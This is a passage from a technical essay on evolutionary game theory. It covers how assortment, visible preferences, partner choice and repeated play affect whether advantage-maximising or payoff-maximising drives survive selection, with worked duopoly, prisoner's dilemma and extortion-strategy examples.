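Negative assortment can help an advantage maximiser, because more of the harm then falls on other types. In the game where each player can refrain or give up 1 to destroy 5 of the other's payoff, an advantage maximiser always harms and a payoff maximiser always refrains. Let r be the probability that a harmer meets a harmer minus the probability that a refrainer meets one, which is consistent with its meaning in the prisoner's dilemma. Harmers then average 1 + 5r less than refrainers, so they do better only if r is below −1/5. Positive assortment widens the gap because harmers suffer more of the attacks. With r = 0.4, they average 3 less than refrainers, compared with 1 less when encounters are random.

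A rare type can't reach that figure in a large population. Suppose harmers make up 1 per cent of the population and never meet each other. Refrainers meet a harmer in only about 1 per cent of their encounters, so r is about −0.01. Even with perfect avoidance, harmers gain only once they make up more than a sixth of the population. If avoidance stays as strong as possible, they then increase to five sixths, where refrainers meet only harmers and both types average 5.

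Strongly negative assortment can therefore maintain a population of mostly advantage maximisers, but it can't help the first few spread. In a small population, r is already negative because an individual can't meet itself, and a single harmer can do better than its neighbours.

### The preference that assortment favours

The cooperators so far inherit a fixed strategy. Alger and Weibull ask what happens when individuals inherit a preference instead and choose their own acts. Writing π(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against y, they define a preference of the form

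u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. The first part is the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its opponent did the same as it does, which resembles Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. They call such an individual *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. With κ = 0 it is a payoff maximiser.

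Their central result is that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals the degree of assortment, r, which is the probability that a very rare mutant meets another mutant of its type. *Homo moralis* with κ = r is evolutionarily stable against every preference that would lead a rare mutant to behave differently, provided that it has a single best reply to each strategy on which a population of its kind could settle. Conversely, if for every strategy there could be a mutant that always plays it, then any preference that leads a population to settle on one particular strategy is unstable, unless a population of *homo moralis* with κ = r could settle on the same strategy.

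A rare mutant that plays z, in a population that plays x, meets its own type with probability r and a resident otherwise. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − r) × π(z, x) + r × π(z, z), which is what *homo moralis* with κ = r maximises when its opponent plays x. If x is the best choice by that measure, no mutant can improve on it.

The result requires a large population in which pairs play a symmetric game. As in the result for random meetings, opponents' preferences must be hidden, and individuals must play an equilibrium given correct beliefs about how likely they are to meet each type. Strategies and payoffs must vary continuously, and the matching process is fixed in advance. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) describes a later version that does not require a single best reply. Neither version shows that *homo moralis* could spread when rare, and Alger and Weibull note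 that little is known in general about how it behaves as a rare mutant.

When assortment is zero, κ is 0, so payoff maximisers are stable, as the dominance argument requires. With any positive assortment, they can be displaced unless they happen to act as *homo moralis* would, for instance when nobody's payoff depends on what others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, individuals with the stable preference may sometimes cooperate. The table compares them with the fixed cooperators and defectors.

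| Assortment r | Fixed types: final share of cooperators | Stable preference: chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

The chance of cooperating is (4r − 1)/(1 + r) for r between 1/4 and 2/3. It rises from zero at a lower r than the share of fixed cooperators does because partial cooperation brings most of the gain. The first cooperator in a pair raises the pair's total payoff from 2 to 5, and the second raises it only from 5 to 6. Full siblings who each inherit a preference from one parent at random have an even chance of inheriting it from the same parent, so r is 1/2 and they would cooperate two thirds of the time.

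A fishing game from Alger's review shows how assortment matters when the two drives lead to different acts. Two individuals fish in the same lake. One who makes effort x while the other makes effort y gets (10 − y/2)x − x². Two payoff maximisers each make an effort of 4 and get 16. An advantage maximiser makes an effort of 5 whatever the other does, because crowding lowers both payoffs by the same amount and so doesn't change the difference between them. Two advantage maximisers get 12.5 each. With assortment of r = 1/2, the stable preference leads to an effort of about 3.6 and a payoff of about 16.5.

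Assortment thus moves the stable effort further from the advantage maximiser's effort. At r = 0, a rare advantage maximiser averages a payoff of 15 among payoff maximisers who get 16. At r = 1/2, it meets its own type half the time and averages 14.2 among residents who get 16.5. The second part of the stable preference also can never include a wish to be ahead, because nobody is ahead when everyone does the same thing.

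That second part also differs from kindness. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or a stag together, worth 3 to each, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In a population of hare hunters, an altruist who cares half as much about the other's payoff as about its own has no reason to switch to stag, because its partner gets 1 either way. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 does switch, because it values hunting stag at half of 3, or 1.5, and hunting hare at only 1. With r = 1/2, mutants who always hunt stag would average 1.5 and invade a population of altruists hunting hare.

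### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take assortment as given, but individuals may produce it by choosing whom to deal with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2023) model a large population in which any two individuals may leave their partners for each other if both would be better off by their own standards. Individuals keep switching until no such pair remains, and their payoffs in the final matches determine which preferences spread.

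In their model, a preference called *parochial efficiency* does at least as well as any competitor. People with this preference get satisfaction only from dealing with their own type, and when they do, they want the pair's total payoff to be as large as possible. They seek each other out, so other types can't exploit them. This works even when nobody can see anyone else's type and people choose partners by outward labels, because a parochial individual who leaves a bad match has no reason to regret it, even if an outsider answers their offer.

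Parochial efficiency is a kind of group-level selfishness, but those who have it are indifferent to outsiders and don't want to beat them. Advantage maximisers do badly under partner choice. One partner's lead is the other's deficit, so no arrangement between two of them can leave both more satisfied than before, and they have no reason to move from a wasteful match to a productive one. Wang and Wu prove that, when types are visible, any preference with this defect has a competitor that does at least as well, and sometimes better.

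The model assumes that finding a new partner takes no time or effort and that every individual always has one. Where searching takes time or animals cannot move far, assortment will depend more on where individuals are born.

### Groups, wars and converts

Animals that stay near their birthplace tend to have relatives as neighbours, which favours restraint, but they also compete with those neighbours for places, which favours harm. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) combines the two effects in a model of very many islands with n adults each. The adults on an island play a game, again without knowing one another's preferences. Their payoffs, which here mean income or food instead of expected offspring, affect how many offspring they leave, and some of the young migrate.

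If the game has only a small effect on survival and reproduction, the stable preference for islands of two adults is

u(x, y) = (1 − λ)(1 − r) × π(x, y) + (1 − λ)r × π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) × [π(x, y) − π(y, x)]

The first two parts are self-interest and the Kantian concern, and the third is competitive advantage. Here r is the relatedness between neighbours, and λ measures how much a gain to one's neighbours reduces one's expected number of offspring, relative to how much an equal gain to oneself increases it. If neighbours' gains have no effect on this number, λ is zero and the third part disappears. If they increase it, λ is negative and the individual prefers its neighbour to have a higher payoff.

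A pure advantage maximiser would need λ = 1 and r = 0, meaning that its neighbour is a complete competitor and unrelated to it. These conditions conflict when preferences are inherited genetically. Competition between neighbours is most intense when few young migrate, but low migration also makes neighbours close relatives. If all adults die after breeding, λ and r are equal on an island of two, whatever the migration rate. The Kantian and competitive parts then have equal weight and cancel out, so individuals behave as payoff maximisers. Biologists call this Taylor's cancellation result.

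To measure the balance in general, Alger and colleagues calculate *scaled relatedness*, the amount of its own payoff that an individual would give up to raise each neighbour's by 1. On an island of two it is

(r − λ) / (1 − λr)

A negative value means that the individual would accept a loss to make its neighbours worse off. Behaviour is therefore hostile on balance when competition outweighs relatedness. The table gives values calculated from the formulas when a tenth of the young migrate or, for culture, when a tenth of those who learn from someone other than their parents learn from someone outside the group. The last row gives the value an advantage maximiser would have.

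| Scenario | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, all adults die after breeding | 0 | 0 |
| Genes, 80% of adults survive to breed again | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Genes and war, 40% risk of war per generation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Culture, no loyalty to parents | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| Culture, 80% loyal to parents | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Advantage maximiser | −1 | −0.11 |

Behaviour is kinder when adults live long, because their survival raises relatedness without making competition for vacant places more local. War has a stronger effect, though the kindness extends only to members of the group. The winning group takes over the losers' island, and a group's strength depends on its members' total payoff, so a neighbour's gain helps protect everyone in the group. In groups of 10 where a tenth of the young migrate, the concern for neighbours' payoffs changes from hostile to friendly once the risk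 of war exceeds about 16 per cent per generation. Even below that level, relatedness is enough to make behaviour kind on balance.

The hostile case arises when preferences spread by imitation. Each child either adopts its parent's preference out of loyalty or looks for a more attractive model, usually among the adults of its own group. Adults then compete for a fixed number of local converts. Scaled relatedness is negative whenever some children are disloyal and some of those children choose a model within the group. Hostility is greatest in small groups where few ideas come from outside and children have little loyalty to their parents, and it fades as groups grow.

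These weights depend on how the population lives, not on the game being played, so the same preference would remain stable if the group took up a new activity, provided that its members understood how their choices affected payoffs there. In this respect the model allows a general drive with a competitive part. But that part comes from local competition for converts, and assortment works against it. Even under the most hostile conditions in the cultural scenario, individuals put less than half as much weight on lowering their neighbours' payoffs as an advantage maximiser would. Assortment can prevent the victory that the dominance argument predicts for the payoff maximiser, but positive assortment favours more restrained individuals and leaves the advantage maximiser further behind.

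## Drives that rivals can see

Premise 2 of the dominance argument is that nobody adjusts their behaviour to another individual's drive. It fails if rivals can detect an advantage maximiser and find it best to give way. This can happen even in a large population where individuals meet at random.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling explored how individuals can benefit from a *commitment*, which binds them in advance to a course of action. Having fewer options can help them by changing what others do. In one hawk–dove game, two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and a hawk gets 15 against a dove's 5. A payoff maximiser that threatens to fight is not very convincing, because it would do better to back down if its rival fought. An advantage maximiser always fights, because fighting puts it 10 ahead of a dove or level with a hawk, while backing down would leave it level with a dove or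 10 behind a hawk. A payoff maximiser that knows this backs down to get 5 rather than 1, and the advantage maximiser gets 15.

To study such cases, Alger and Weibull used the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, inherited preferences guide individuals' choices, and the resulting payoffs determine how many offspring they have. A preference for something other than payoff can therefore spread if having it leads to a higher payoff.

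### A duopoly with visible drives

A *duopoly* is a market with two sellers. Suppose they produce quantities q₁ and q₂ at no cost and sell everything at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. The first seller's payoff is

π₁ = q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

and profit here stands for expected offspring. Sellers come from a large population, meet in random pairs and recognise each other's drives.

A payoff maximiser's best reply to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2. Two payoff maximisers therefore produce 4 each, the price is 4, and each earns 16. An advantage maximiser wants the largest possible difference between the two payoffs, which is

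π₁ − π₂ = (12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²)

The advantage maximiser controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q₁ = 6, so it produces 6 whatever its rival does. A payoff maximiser that knows this produces 3. The price is then 3, so the advantage maximiser earns 18 and the payoff maximiser earns 9. Two advantage maximisers produce 12 in total, so the price falls to zero. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

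| | Meets payoff maximiser | Meets advantage maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 16 | 9 |
| Advantage maximiser | 18 | 0 |

Each type can invade the other. A rare advantage maximiser earns 18 among payoff maximisers earning 16, and a rare payoff maximiser earns 9 among advantage maximisers earning nothing. If a is the share of advantage maximisers, they average 18(1 − a) and payoff maximisers average 16(1 − a) + 9a. These averages are equal when a = 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Both types then average about 14.7, less than the 16 that payoff maximisers earn in a population of their own.

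The advantage maximiser gains only because its rival cuts production from 4 to 3. If the rival had failed to recognise it and kept producing 4, the advantage maximiser would have earned 12.

Milder drives are also possible. Suppose an individual maximises its own payoff minus w times its rival's payoff. A payoff maximiser has w = 0 and an advantage maximiser has w = 1. The next table adds a type with w between 0 and 1.

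| Weight w | Meets w = 0 | Meets w = 1/3 | Meets w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The intermediate type can invade the mixture with 2/11 advantage maximisers, where it earns about 15.6 on average. Once this type has taken over, no other weight can invade. An individual with w = 1/3 replies to an output of q by producing 6 − q/3, so its rival earns q × (6 − 2q/3). The rival earns the most when q = 4.5, which is what another individual with w = 1/3 would produce. Both then earn 13.5.

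A full drive for advantage is too strong in this population because there is less to gain from pushing a rival that is itself competitive. A payoff maximiser cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit that its rival produces, but an individual with w = 1/3 cuts its output by only a third of a unit.

### Why a slight distortion pays

The duopoly is an instance of a more general result. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion increases the player's actual payoff when opponents can see it. Selection then cannot lead to a population of only payoff maximisers.

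In the proof, a distortion affects a player's payoff in two ways. It changes the player's own behaviour, which lowers the payoff, and it changes the opponent's behaviour, which may raise it. A slight deviation from the best choice lowers the payoff very little, because the payoff curve is almost flat there, but the effect of the opponent's response need not be so small. In the duopoly, a competitive weight of 0.1 lowers a player's payoff by 0.04 if its payoff-maximising rival doesn't notice the weight, but raises it by 0.48 if the rival does. Doubling the weight to 0.2 quadruples the loss to 0.16 and raises the gain to about 0.88. The gain is therefore many times larger than the loss when the weight is small enough.

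"Almost every" means, roughly, that a game picked at random has the property with probability one. The theorem assumes that choices vary continuously and that equilibrium choices are not at the limits of the available range. It doesn't cover games with only a few distinct acts, where a slight distortion may have no effect on behaviour. For example, a slightly altruistic player still defects in the prisoner's dilemma if defecting gains enough.

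The theorem doesn't require the distortion to be competitive. A little spite and a little kindness have opposite effects on a player's payoff, and which one raises it depends on how rivals respond. In the duopoly, a spiteful player produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. Economists call acts *strategic substitutes* when, as here, more from one player leads the rival to do less, and *strategic complements* when it leads the rival to do more.

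Prices are often complements. Suppose each of two sellers sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, again at no cost. Two payoff maximisers charge 4 and earn 32 each. An advantage maximiser charges 3 to draw customers away, but its rival responds by cutting its own price to 3.75. The advantage maximiser then earns 29.25, less than the 32 it would have earned as a payoff maximiser. A kind seller can earn more than a payoff maximiser because it keeps its price up, which leads its rival to charge more too.

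Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, work out the stable preference for games in which the payoff is (α − b × rival's act − own act) × own act. The stable weight on the rival's payoff is −b/(2 + b), where a negative weight means spite. In the duopoly, b = 1, so the weight is −1/3. The price game is equivalent to one with b = −1/2, so the weight is +1/3 and each seller counts a third of its rival's profit as its own. Both then charge 4.5 and earn 33.75. Visible drives leave sellers worse off in the duopoly but better off in the price game.

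Earlier economists had shown that these weights are stable. Heifetz and colleagues add that the population converges to them from any starting mixture that includes all weights between −1 and 1, provided that the players' effects on each other are fairly weak (b between −1/2 and 2/5, but not zero). The earlier work also shows that which preferences are stable depends on which ones can arise. Bester and Güth studied this family of games in 1998, allowing altruism but not spite, and found that payoff maximisers were stable whenever b was positive. When Bolle allowed spite as well two years later, payoff maximisers were no longer stable.

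*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) also presents a model in which selection can favour caring about others, because such preferences make cooperation a rational response. In this model too, players know each other's preferences.

### Beating a rival and beating the population

Competitive players may beat their opponents and still be removed by selection in a large population. The table compares the duopoly and the price game with the two-player spending contest for a prize of 100. In all three, rivals can see each other's drives.

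| | Duopoly | Price game | Spending contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two payoff maximisers | 16 | 32 | 25 |
| Advantage maximiser facing a payoff maximiser | 18 | 29.25 | 22.2 |
| Payoff maximiser facing an advantage maximiser | 9 | 28.1 | 11.1 |
| Each of two advantage maximisers | 0 | 27 | 0 |

The advantage maximiser finishes ahead of its payoff-maximising rival in every game. But the duopoly is the only game in which it earns more than payoff maximisers earn from one another. In the other two, a payoff maximiser would earn more than an advantage maximiser against the same rival, whichever type that rival was, so the drive for advantage is strictly dominated even though rivals can see it.

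The spending contest is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem. When both players spend 25, a small change in one player's spending gives the other no reason to change its own, so the indirect effect disappears. A player who commits to spending x against a payoff maximiser earns 10√x − x, which is largest at x = 25, the amount a payoff maximiser would spend anyway.

A general drive for advantage operates in all three games. If the games were equally common and their payoffs measured the same thing, a rare advantage maximiser would average about 23.2, compared with 24.3 for the payoff maximisers around it. Its success in the duopoly would not make up for its losses elsewhere.

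*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) identifies broad conditions under which competitive players earn more than their opponents. These players care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the average payoff in the game. In a two-player game with strategic complements, such a player earns more than a payoff-maximising opponent in any equilibrium where the two act differently. If the competitive player earned less, it could copy its opponent's action, which would raise its own payoff and close the gap, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

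With strategic substitutes, the result also requires that more of one player's action always harms the other player, or always helps, and that the original game has only one equilibrium. The hawk–dove game has more than one. A player who cares about both its own payoff and its relative payoff may prefer to yield and get 5 while the hawk gets 15, rather than fight and get 1, so it can end up as the dove. A strong enough concern for relative payoff prevents this. Hehenkamp's *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* extends the analysis to further games, including two-player spending contests.

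Koçkesen and colleagues apply their results to a finite population in which everyone takes part in the same game. A single competitive mutant then earns at least as much as every other individual, so selection cannot remove it. This result combines the effects of a visible drive and a small population. In a large population of separate pairs, finishing ahead of one opponent is not enough to protect a mutant from selection, as the price game shows.

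Their work also covers firms whose owners hire managers. An owner who cares only about profit may still gain by paying a manager partly for beating the competition, if rivals know about the contract. In the duopoly, an owner facing a payoff-maximising firm could raise profits from 16 to 18 by hiring a manager who maximises advantage.

Other traits can have the same effect. Heifetz and colleagues study overconfident players, who care only about their own payoff but overestimate what their efforts will bring. In the duopoly, the stable error is to believe that the price is 14.4 − q₁ − q₂ when it is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Each player produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, even less than two players with a competitive weight of 1/3. A habit of producing 6 would work as well as a drive for advantage, since the advantage maximiser always produces 6. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity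 Costs* makes a similar point about kindness, which selection need not favour if individuals can commit directly to an act. Selection can therefore favour visible aggression without favouring a drive to win.

### Hidden and half-hidden drives

If nobody can recognise drives, payoff maximisers again earn more than advantage maximisers. Suppose payoff maximisers in the duopoly know how common each type is but not which type they face. They all produce the same quantity q, which falls from 4 to 3 as advantage maximisers go from very rare to very common. An advantage maximiser still produces 6, and its average payoff is lower than a payoff maximiser's by (6 − q)². This shortfall is at least 4 in every mixture, so the elimination proof applies and the drive for advantage dies out.

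Ok and Vega-Redondo's result on societies of anonymous groups is one version of this conclusion. Ely and Yilankaya reached another in 2001, showing that stable populations with hidden preferences must behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the payoff game. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) shows that the same condition holds when players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. If a population behaved in any other way, a payoff maximiser could choose a better act, and others, unable to see its preferences, would treat it no differently.

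Animals and people may recognise a rival's drive only some of the time. In the duopoly, a rare advantage maximiser earns 18 when its payoff-maximising rival recognises its drive and 12 when it doesn't, so it can invade only if recognition occurs in more than two thirds of encounters. Milder competitive drives can invade when recognition is much less frequent. The table gives the stable weight when recognition is mutual in some encounters and absent in the rest.

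| Chance of recognition | Stable competitive weight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 14.6 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 15.7 |
| 0% | 0 | 16 |

Heifetz and colleagues find the same pattern for overconfidence. The stable bias shrinks as rivals recognise it less often, and disappears only if rivals never recognise it or the players don't affect each other. Partial visibility is therefore enough to stop payoff maximisers from taking over, but it favours individuals who differ from them only slightly.

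Recognising a rival's competitive drive also matters less in a very large group. *Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games* (2019) models a very large society whose members all interact at once. In any mixture of types, those who care only about their own payoff have the highest fitness. For example, one driver has almost no effect on a city's traffic, so other drivers have no reason to change their routes even if they know that driver is competitive.

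Players may not need to know each other's drives. If the same two sellers meet repeatedly, a payoff maximiser may notice that its rival keeps producing 6 and, without knowing why, adjust its own output to 3. Heifetz and colleagues mention such learning as a reason to expect the same outcomes as with visible preferences. That expectation depends on players responding only to what their rival has just done. A player who looks further ahead might produce 6 for a while to make its rival cut output.

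### Bluffing

Impostors can exploit a drive that works by being visible. Suppose a payoff maximiser looks exactly like an advantage maximiser. Its rival expects it to produce 6 and cuts production to 3. The impostor then produces 4.5, its best reply to 3, and earns 20.25 instead of the 18 that a real advantage maximiser would earn.

The dominance argument applies again among individuals that look alike, because rivals treat them the same way. Against a rival that produces r, a real advantage maximiser earns r²/4 less than an impostor. Selection therefore favours impostors over the type they imitate. As impostors become more common, a fierce appearance becomes a less reliable sign of a commitment to produce 6, and rivals have less reason to yield.

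The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that honest signs of character can survive because hiding one's emotions has drawbacks. People blush when they lie, for instance, as part of a set of automatic bodily reactions that also prepare them for danger. A mutant who could control these reactions might lie more successfully but respond more slowly to a predator.

Heifetz and colleagues model this idea by letting players exaggerate their overconfidence, which reduces their payoff by c times the square of the exaggeration. In the stable population, players display a bias (1 + 4c)/(4c) times their real one. They look 25 per cent more overconfident than they are when c = 1, and three and a half times as overconfident when c = 0.1. The real bias shrinks towards zero as c falls. A competitive drive could likewise survive only to the extent that faking it reduced the faker's payoff.

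Some commitments are hard to fake because displaying them has the same consequences as having them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) gives the example of people who visibly hand their decisions to an AI agent that restricts what they can do. A selfish person can copy this choice only by accepting the same restriction. An animal's heavy weapon may be similarly hard to fake, but a threatening posture is much easier.

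### The secret handshake

The population with a competitive weight of 1/3 resists every other weight, but it may not resist a more flexible type. Its members earn 13.5 each, while two sellers who each produced 3 would earn 18 each. Mutants could earn that higher amount from each other if they recognised their own type by some sign, produced 3 when they met it and otherwise behaved like the residents. They would still earn 13.5 from the residents, as the residents do themselves. If they made up 1 per cent of the population, they would average 0.045 more than the residents, and their lead would grow as they spread.

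Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990 and called it the "secret handshake". It can undermine any population whose members could all do better by acting differently together, including a population of payoff maximisers, who earn 16 each in the duopoly. The mutants must be truly willing to cooperate with their own kind, because each could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other produced 3. An impostor that copied the sign and produced 4.5 would outcompete them, so easy imitation threatens signals of cooperation as well as signals of aggression.

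In 2007 Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied what happens when any preference can arise by mutation. If players always observe each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, which in their symmetric games means that no other act would earn more if both players chose it. In the duopoly, the only efficient output is 3, so neither the population of payoff maximisers nor the competitive one that replaced it is stable. The competitive weight of 1/3 was stable in the earlier calculation only because mutants were limited to preferences that put some fixed weight on a rival's payoff.

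Efficiency is necessary for stability but does not guarantee it. Sellers who always produced 3 would earn only 13.5 against a payoff maximiser, who would earn 20.25. Cooperators therefore need some way to avoid exploitation, such as producing more when they meet outsiders.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also let players observe a given opponent's preferences only with probability p. When p is close to 1, stable outcomes in which players don't randomise must still be efficient. When p is close to zero, they must be Nash equilibria. But even a small chance of recognition can unsettle an equilibrium that seems secure. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, suppose that mutants cooperate when they recognise their own type and defect otherwise. Each player recognises the other independently with probability p, so two mutants average

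1 + 3p − p²

when they meet, compared with 1 for two ordinary defectors. With p = 0.1, this is 1.29. The mutants can therefore invade a population of defectors however rarely they recognise each other.

This result depends on recognition being reliable when it occurs. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. (A Nash equilibrium is strict if anyone who switched strategy alone would do worse.) When cooperative mutants are rare and the signal is unreliable, most individuals who seem to be fellow mutants are defectors.

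Slightly noisy signals may still allow cooperation, depending on how much players gain by defecting. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, studies players who are biased towards one of two acts and receive fairly accurate signals of each other's biases. Cooperation can be stable in prisoner's dilemmas where players gain less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma used here doesn't meet this condition, because players gain more by defecting against a cooperator. Norman describes the hawk–dove game as more like an "arms race" in biases, which makes it one of the more favourable settings for visible aggression.

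### Rivals who can leave

All of these gains from visible aggression depend on rivals being unable to leave. If individuals can choose their partners, being visibly aggressive can become a disadvantage. In the duopoly, a payoff maximiser earns 9 with an advantage maximiser but 16 with another payoff maximiser. Any two payoff maximisers paired with advantage maximisers would therefore leave them for each other. The advantage maximisers would then have to deal with one another and earn nothing.

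Wang and Wu show that when types are visible, neither selfishness nor caring only about a pair's total payoff is sure to succeed. Two selfish individuals may settle for an inefficient outcome, like the payoff maximisers who earn 16 each when they could earn 18. An individual who cares only about the total is easy to exploit. If its partner is an advantage maximiser producing 6, it maximises the total by producing nothing. The advantage maximiser then earns 36, and the other individual has no wish to leave because no other pair could earn a larger total.

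Parochial efficiency avoids both problems, and so does a preference that Wang and Wu call "morally constrained selfish". Individuals with this preference care first about reaching the largest total payoff and then about their own share of it. If one of them gets a poor share, it can leave for another of its type and divide the largest total equally. A fixed compromise between one's own payoff and the total is less reliable, because for any such compromise another type does better in some game.

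If types are hidden, morally constrained selfish individuals may lose this protection. An individual with a bad partner cannot be sure that the next one will cooperate, so it may not leave. Of the two preferences, only the parochial one keeps its advantage when types are hidden.

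## Repeated games and strategies that never lose a match

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, an advantage maximiser and a payoff maximiser both defect, but they can behave differently when the same two individuals play many rounds. Suppose the payoffs in each round are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. A payoff maximiser that knows the opponent's rule cooperates and gets 3 a round. An advantage maximiser defects throughout, because it then finishes 5 points ahead, whereas cooperating would leave it level. It gets 5 in the first round but only 1 in each later round. The opponent reacts only to past acts, which premise 2 of the dominance argument allows.

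### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average payoff won. The first tournament had 14 entries, and the winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs. Many of the entrants knew the first result, but Tit for Tat won again.

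Yet Tit for Tat can never finish a match ahead. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can't exploit its opponent more often than its opponent exploits it. It either draws or loses by at most 5 points. The table gives the row player's total payoff over 151 rounds, the average length of a match in the second tournament.

| | Meets Tit for Tat | Meets a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 453 | 150 |
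| Constant defector | 155 | 151 |

The defector wins its match against Tit for Tat by 155 to 150. But in a large population where pairs meet at random, Tit for Tat has the higher average payoff once more than one individual in 299 plays it. Axelrod listed a lack of envy among the reasons for Tit for Tat's success, along with never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving and being simple.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, which made it clearer how far this success depended on the other entries. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. The entries were unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75 per cent. When 1 per cent of moves went wrong at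 random, Tit for Tat fell out of the top ten, and the winner cooperated slightly less than average. Mistakes hurt Tit for Tat badly because a single accidental defection makes two copies take turns exploiting each other. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, they average 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 programs. Computers had trained most of the leading programs by trial and error. These programs cooperated with one another but exploited weaker ones, and the advice that best fitted their behaviour included "Be a little envious." This is some evidence that competitiveness is advantageous, but only against a fixed list of opponents. Under selection, the weak programs would become rarer and the programs that exploited them would lose part of their payoff, as type B did when type C died out in the earlier example of elimination in rounds.

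### Forcing an unequal split

Tit for Tat keeps the two players' payoffs nearly equal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also force an unequal split. A player's *surplus* is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. An *extortioner* makes its own surplus a fixed multiple of its opponent's. The table gives Press and Dyson's rule for a multiple of 3, which requires the extortioner to remember only the last round.

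| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5, 0 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works because the number in each row's last column, divided by 26, equals the average change from the extortioner's last move to its next, counting cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. After mutual cooperation, the next move averages 22/26, a fall of 4/26. If only the opponent defected, the average fall is 13/26. If only the extortioner defected, the average rise is 7/26, and after mutual defection there is no change.

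Over a long match, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's move is always 0 or 1 and so cannot keep rising or falling. The last column must therefore average zero too, whatever the opponent does, which means that

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

Press and Dyson proved this using determinants and called the wider family of rules that fix such a relation *zero-determinant* strategies. The more elementary argument used here comes from *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). More recently, *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) uses an inequality, instead of the usual exact relation, to describe what these strategies achieve.

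Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 and its opponent 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. The opponent can't do better, since it can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. An extortioner with a multiple of 5 would get 3.94 and leave its opponent 1.59. As the multiple grows, the opponent has less reason to cooperate because its payoff approaches 1.

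The "evolutionary" opponent in the title of Press and Dyson's paper is a single player that keeps adjusting its strategy to increase its own payoff, while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. The title is therefore not a claim that extortion wins under natural selection, though it may suggest one. In the simulations they show, such opponents always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff. An opponent that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate and hold out for a better split, as in the ultimatum game. Extortion therefore depends on commitment, as do the visible drives in the previous section.

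### When extortioners meet each other

Under natural selection, a successful extortioner's descendants increasingly meet one another. Each would have to get three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Two extortioners therefore get 1 each, the same as two constant defectors would.

An unconditional cooperator can invade a population of extortioners, even though it loses every match to them, because it gets 1.91 against them while they get 1 against each other. Extortioners can also invade a population of cooperators, getting 3.73 where the cooperators get 3. If no other strategies exist, the population settles at four ninths extortioners, and both types average about 2.5. A constant defector could invade this mixture because it would average about 3.2, getting 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each extortioner.

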